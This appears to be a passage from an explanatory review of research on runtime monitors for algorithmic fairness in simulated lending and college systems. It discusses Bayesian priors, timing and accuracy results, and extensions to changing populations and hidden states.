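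None of this limits how often the interval is wrong for one particular bank. If the prior is far from that bank's true rates, the interval may miss the true gap in nearly every run, for a long time. "Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness" defends such intervals on the grounds that "from the Bayesian perspective, the ground truth does not exist", only a distribution that changes with the data. Bayesian statistics doesn't require this claim, because a Bayesian can accept that a bank has one fixed approval rate and use the distribution to describe uncertainty about it. The paper's own argument that a good prior speeds up convergence to "the true value" also assumes that there is one.

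### When the bank and the regulator disagree

Henzinger and colleagues base the choice of monitor on whether the user wants an objective evaluation or a subjective one relative to a prior. The frequentist monitor is objective in that it needs no prior, but it still relies on the Markov assumption and, for equal opportunity, on two repayment rates supplied by the user. The Bayesian monitor makes sense for a bank that audits itself and has relevant experience to include in the prior. It is harder to defend when the bank and its regulator have different interests.

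Suppose the bank has approved 600 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 400 of 1,000 from group B. The regulator starts with uniform priors and gets an interval of about 0.10 to 0.30 for the gap. The bank is confident that it approves half of each group, so it chooses a prior equivalent to 2,000 approvals and 2,000 refusals for each group. Its interval runs from about −0.005 to 0.085, which includes 0 and does not overlap the regulator's. Each interval is correct under its own priors, and Theorem 4 is no basis for choosing between them.

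The prior's parameters work like counts, so the regulator can at least ask what they are based on. The bank is claiming to know as much as it would have learned from 4,000 earlier decisions per group. If it has records of those decisions, and neither its lending rule nor its applicants have changed since, either monitor could process them as ordinary data. Without such records, the prior expresses only the bank's opinion of its own fairness.

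Matrix beta priors also cannot express the belief most relevant to this dispute, that the bank treats both groups alike, whatever its approval rate. The rows are independent, so learning group A's rate does not change the prior for group B's. The bank can make a small gap likely only by being confident about each rate separately. Uniform priors give only about a 10% chance that the gap is within 0.05 of zero, so they are not neutral about it.

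More data eventually reduces the disagreement. *Predictive Bayesian selection of multistep Markov chains* notes that in large samples the posterior is not sensitive to the prior's parameters, if those parameters are bounded. A prior as strong as the bank's requires a lot of data. If the true rates are 0.6 and 0.4, the bank's interval would typically include the true gap of 0.2 only after about 62,000 people from each group had applied. By then the frequentist monitor would have an error of about 0.01.

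## What did the case studies show, and what has followed from the paper?

Henzinger, Karimi, Kueffner and Mallik tested their monitors on three simulated systems: a biased bank monitored for demographic parity, a fair bank monitored for equal opportunity, and a college monitored for social burden. One thread simulated a long run of the Markov chain and passed each new state to the monitor, which ran in a second thread. They wrote the tool in Rust, ran it on a 2017 MacBook Pro, and published it with scripts to repeat the experiments.

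### Speed

The table gives the monitors' average processing time per event, in microseconds (millionths of a second), and the number of registers (variables that store numbers) they used.

| Property | Operations in the PSE | Time, frequentist | Time, Bayesian | Registers, frequentist | Registers, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 1 | 13.0 | 29.3 | 15 | 17 |
| Equal opportunity | 5 | 21.6 | 31.0 | 29 | 27 |
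| Social burden | 19 | 53.8 | 184.6 | 46 | 102 |

The frequentist monitor takes 13 microseconds to process an event. To bring the error for demographic parity down to 0.1, it needs 738 pairs of applicants, or at most about 6,000 events if the groups are the same size. It would process those events in less than a tenth of a second, so the time needed to reach that error depends almost entirely on how fast people apply for loans.

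The Bayesian monitor was slower in all three tests, probably because it also has to estimate the square of the PSE. For social burden, the PSE is a sum of ten terms, and its square has 55.

These times cover only the kinds of expression that take less computation to monitor, since none of the three properties involves division by a transition probability. Henzinger and colleagues report no times for disparate impact, or for expressions where the computation needed can grow exponentially with the expression's size.

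### Accuracy

The paper plots 95% intervals averaged over 10 runs, along with the true values calculated from the simulated chains. The frequentist intervals were centred on the true values, which the authors describe as "empirically showing that they are always objectively correct". The plots cannot show this, because if the interval is too high in one run and too low in another, the average of the two can still be centred on the true value.

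Ten runs are also too few to check a 95% guarantee. Even if the intervals missed the true value 20% of the time, instead of the permitted 5%, ten runs would still show no misses about 11% of the time. The plots are evidence that the program has no large systematic error, but the justification for the confidence level is the proof.

The Bayesian intervals depended heavily on the choice of prior and often missed the true values. This does not contradict their guarantee, which applies to chains drawn from the prior, not to one fixed chain. A direct test would draw many chains from the prior, run the monitor on each, and count how often the interval contained that chain's true value, but the paper does not report one.

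In every experiment, the events came from a Markov chain that met the monitors' assumptions. The experiments therefore test the monitors' speed, and their correctness when those assumptions hold. They do not include a trained model, records of real decisions, or a system that changes over time.

### What happens if the bank changes

The paper's error formula can be used to calculate how a change in a system's behavior would affect the monitor's estimate. Suppose applicants alternate between two groups, and a bank treats the groups alike for 10,000 pairs. It then retrains its model, and the gap in approval rates jumps to 0.2. After 1,000 more pairs, the frequentist monitor would typically report a gap of 0.018 ± 0.026. This interval still includes 0 and lies far below the current gap.

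A monitor started at the change would typically exclude 0 from its interval after about 185 pairs. The original monitor would need about 1,450, because it averages the new decisions with all the old ones. Its interval would not reach 0.2 until more than 500,000 pairs after the change. Using only the latest 1,000 pairs would speed up detection, but the error would never fall below 0.086.

The interval in this example, 0.018 ± 0.026, is still a valid estimate of the average gap over the whole run, because Hoeffding's inequality allows independent samples to have different means. In their 2025 survey of fairness at runtime, Cano and colleagues consider a series of coins whose biases may differ. Their measures include the average bias of all the coins so far and the bias of the latest coin. These two are equal if the coin never changes, so there was no need to separate them in the 2023 paper.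 For the bank, the average is 0.018 and the latest value is 0.2. A regulator deciding whether to intervene needs the latest value, though the average might be useful for assessing past harm.

The survey also shows that no monitor can handle every possible kind of change, so a monitor for a changing system has to assume something about how the system changes. For example, a coin might land tails on every toss until some unknown point and heads on every toss after it. An observer who has seen only tails cannot know whether the switch will ever come, and so cannot estimate the long-run share of heads.

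### Monitors for a changing population

One such assumption comes from *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, which the same four authors presented in June 2023 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Their lending monitor estimates the current difference between two groups' average credit scores. A bank can widen this difference even if it approves eligible people from both groups at the same rate. If borrowers from the disadvantaged group default more often, their scores fall and lower the group's average.

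The monitor must have a "change function" that gives the exact effect of each event on a group's average. In the simulated bank, a repaid loan raises the borrower's score by one point, a default lowers it by one point, and a refusal leaves it unchanged, but scores cannot go above the top or below the bottom of the scale. Within those limits, one repayment in a group of N people raises the average by 1/N.

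Since every change is known, the monitor only has to estimate the starting average. "Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness" illustrates the method with a coin whose bias shifts by a known amount after each toss, up after heads and down after tails. Suppose the shift is 0.01 and the first three tosses are heads, heads and tails. The monitor counts heads as 1 and tails as 0, then subtracts the shift accumulated before each toss, which gives 1, 0.99 and −0.02. The average, about 0.657, is its estimate of the starting bias. Adding back the shift of 0.02 gives an estimate of 0.677 for the bias at the third toss.

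Three tosses are far too few for a useful estimate, but the method is unbiased, and the authors prove a pointwise guarantee for its intervals. The proof is harder than for a fixed chain because each outcome affects the probabilities of later ones. For the lending monitor, the printed formula gives an error of about 19% of the range of scores after 1,000 applicants from each group. That error is twice as large as necessary because the formula uses a looser value than the standard one for the spread of a bounded quantity.

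For the change function, the monitor needs the size of each group, the rule for updating scores, and each applicant's score. The averages must also change only through the observed loans. In practice, credit scores also depend on rent, other debts and much else, and people join and leave the population. The authors list relaxing the change function's requirements as future work.

This monitor also would not solve the problem of the bank that retrained its model. The bank can change its lending rule freely, but only because the monitor tracks credit scores rather than approval rates. There is no change function for the gap in approval rates, because no single event reveals that the gap has jumped from 0 to 0.2.

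Henzinger and colleagues tested the method on simulations from ml-fairness-gym, a software package for studying the long-term effects of decisions. They compared a bank that maximised reward with one that also enforced equal opportunity. The reward-maximising bank became fairer in the long run, as measured by the gap in credit scores, and earlier simulations had found the same. The monitor took about 3 microseconds per update to track the gap. In a second test, a system divided limited attention among several locations to find incidents, and the monitor compared the chances of discovery in two of them, taking about 28 microseconds per update.

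### Monitors that see only part of the system

*Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations*, also from 2023, returns to fixed probabilities, but the monitor sees only a label for each state. For example, it may see that an applicant belongs to group A but not their credit score. The labels may not form a Markov chain even though the hidden states do, so successive observations can depend on each other in ways the original method does not account for.

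Henzinger and colleagues therefore use a different inequality, which needs more assumptions. The chain must already have settled into its long-run behaviour, and it must not move in a fixed cycle. The user must also know an upper bound on the chain's mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps until its starting state has little effect on its current state.

They use two coins to show why some such assumptions are necessary. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other tails 90% of the time. If someone picks a coin at random before every toss, the results are balanced in the long run. If they pick a coin once and keep using it, heads and tails are still equally likely before the choice, but every run is heavily biased. An observer who sees one run cannot learn about the coin that was not chosen.

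The paper also introduces a richer notation than PSEs. It can express quantities based on averages, such as the difference between two groups' mean salaries, and unlike PSEs it allows division by a sum of probabilities.

The monitor can need a very large amount of data. Henzinger and colleagues tested it on a simulated lending system with 171 hidden states, for which their bound on the mixing time was about 170,590 steps. They ran it for about 700 million steps, until its central estimate had almost stopped changing. The 95% interval still ran from −1 to 1, which covers every value the gap could take.

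The authors then projected how long the monitor would need to reach an error of 0.1:

- About 4 billion observations for the difference between two joint probabilities: that the next applicant is from group A and gets a loan, and that the next applicant is from group B and gets one.
- About a trillion observations for demographic parity, which requires dividing these probabilities by each group's share of applicants. The division magnifies the errors.

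If each loan application produced three observations, a trillion observations would require more than 300 billion applications. Processing that many observations at the measured average of 47 microseconds per update would take about a year and a half.

Henzinger and colleagues attribute the wide intervals to the pessimistic bound on the mixing time and to the division. For a given error, the number of observations needed is proportional to the bound. To show the bound's effect, they simulated a random walk on the corners of a cube, using bounds of about 205 steps and 7.45 steps. By their formula, the looser bound makes the interval about five times as wide.

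A better bound might not fully solve the problem in the lending example, because part of the long mixing time may be a real property of the chain. The authors had added a rare extra pause so that the chain would not move in a fixed cycle, but the starting point of an almost cyclic chain can still affect its state for a long time.

### The 2025 extension and related tools

*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) combines the original paper with the work on hidden states and adds time-uniform guarantees for both, but leaves out the Bayesian monitor. It also redefines fairness for hidden states as the value that the observed run approaches over time. In the example of the person who picks one coin and keeps it, this value is the bias of the chosen coin. The monitors for hidden states still need the earlier assumptions.

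The extension adds little experimental evidence. Henzinger and colleagues reprint the frequentist monitor's times and register counts from the original paper, and their case studies use only pointwise monitors. The evaluation with hidden states also repeats the 2023 results, although the error formula has changed. Under the new formula, a pattern of n consecutive events needs about n times as many observations to reach the same error. If the projections of 4 billion and a trillion came from the older formula, they are too low.

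Some of the authors have also worked on individual fairness. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, by Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), describes monitors that raise an alarm when a system has treated two similar inputs very differently.

In 2025, Cano, Henzinger and colleagues presented fairness shields, which change a system's decisions to keep it fair, whereas monitors only observe them. According to Henzinger and colleagues, the shields need precise knowledge of the probabilities of the decision-maker's inputs and outputs, which the monitors were designed to work without. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) is a more recent paper on shields.

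### Work by other researchers

The closest work by another group is *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, from CISPA, a German research centre for information security. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues also aim to check a decision system while it runs, but they write their fairness properties in RTLola, a language for monitoring data streams, instead of as PSEs over a Markov chain. They tested their approach on real data from COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending, while the 2023 paper used only simulations. The applications of the group's tool FairMon (2026) include COMPAS and EU content moderation records.

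Published criticism of the 2023 paper from outside the group is hard to find. Henzinger and colleagues call their error bounds "conservative" in the conclusion and say that some practical applications will need looser assumptions that allow for hidden states and probabilities that change over time.
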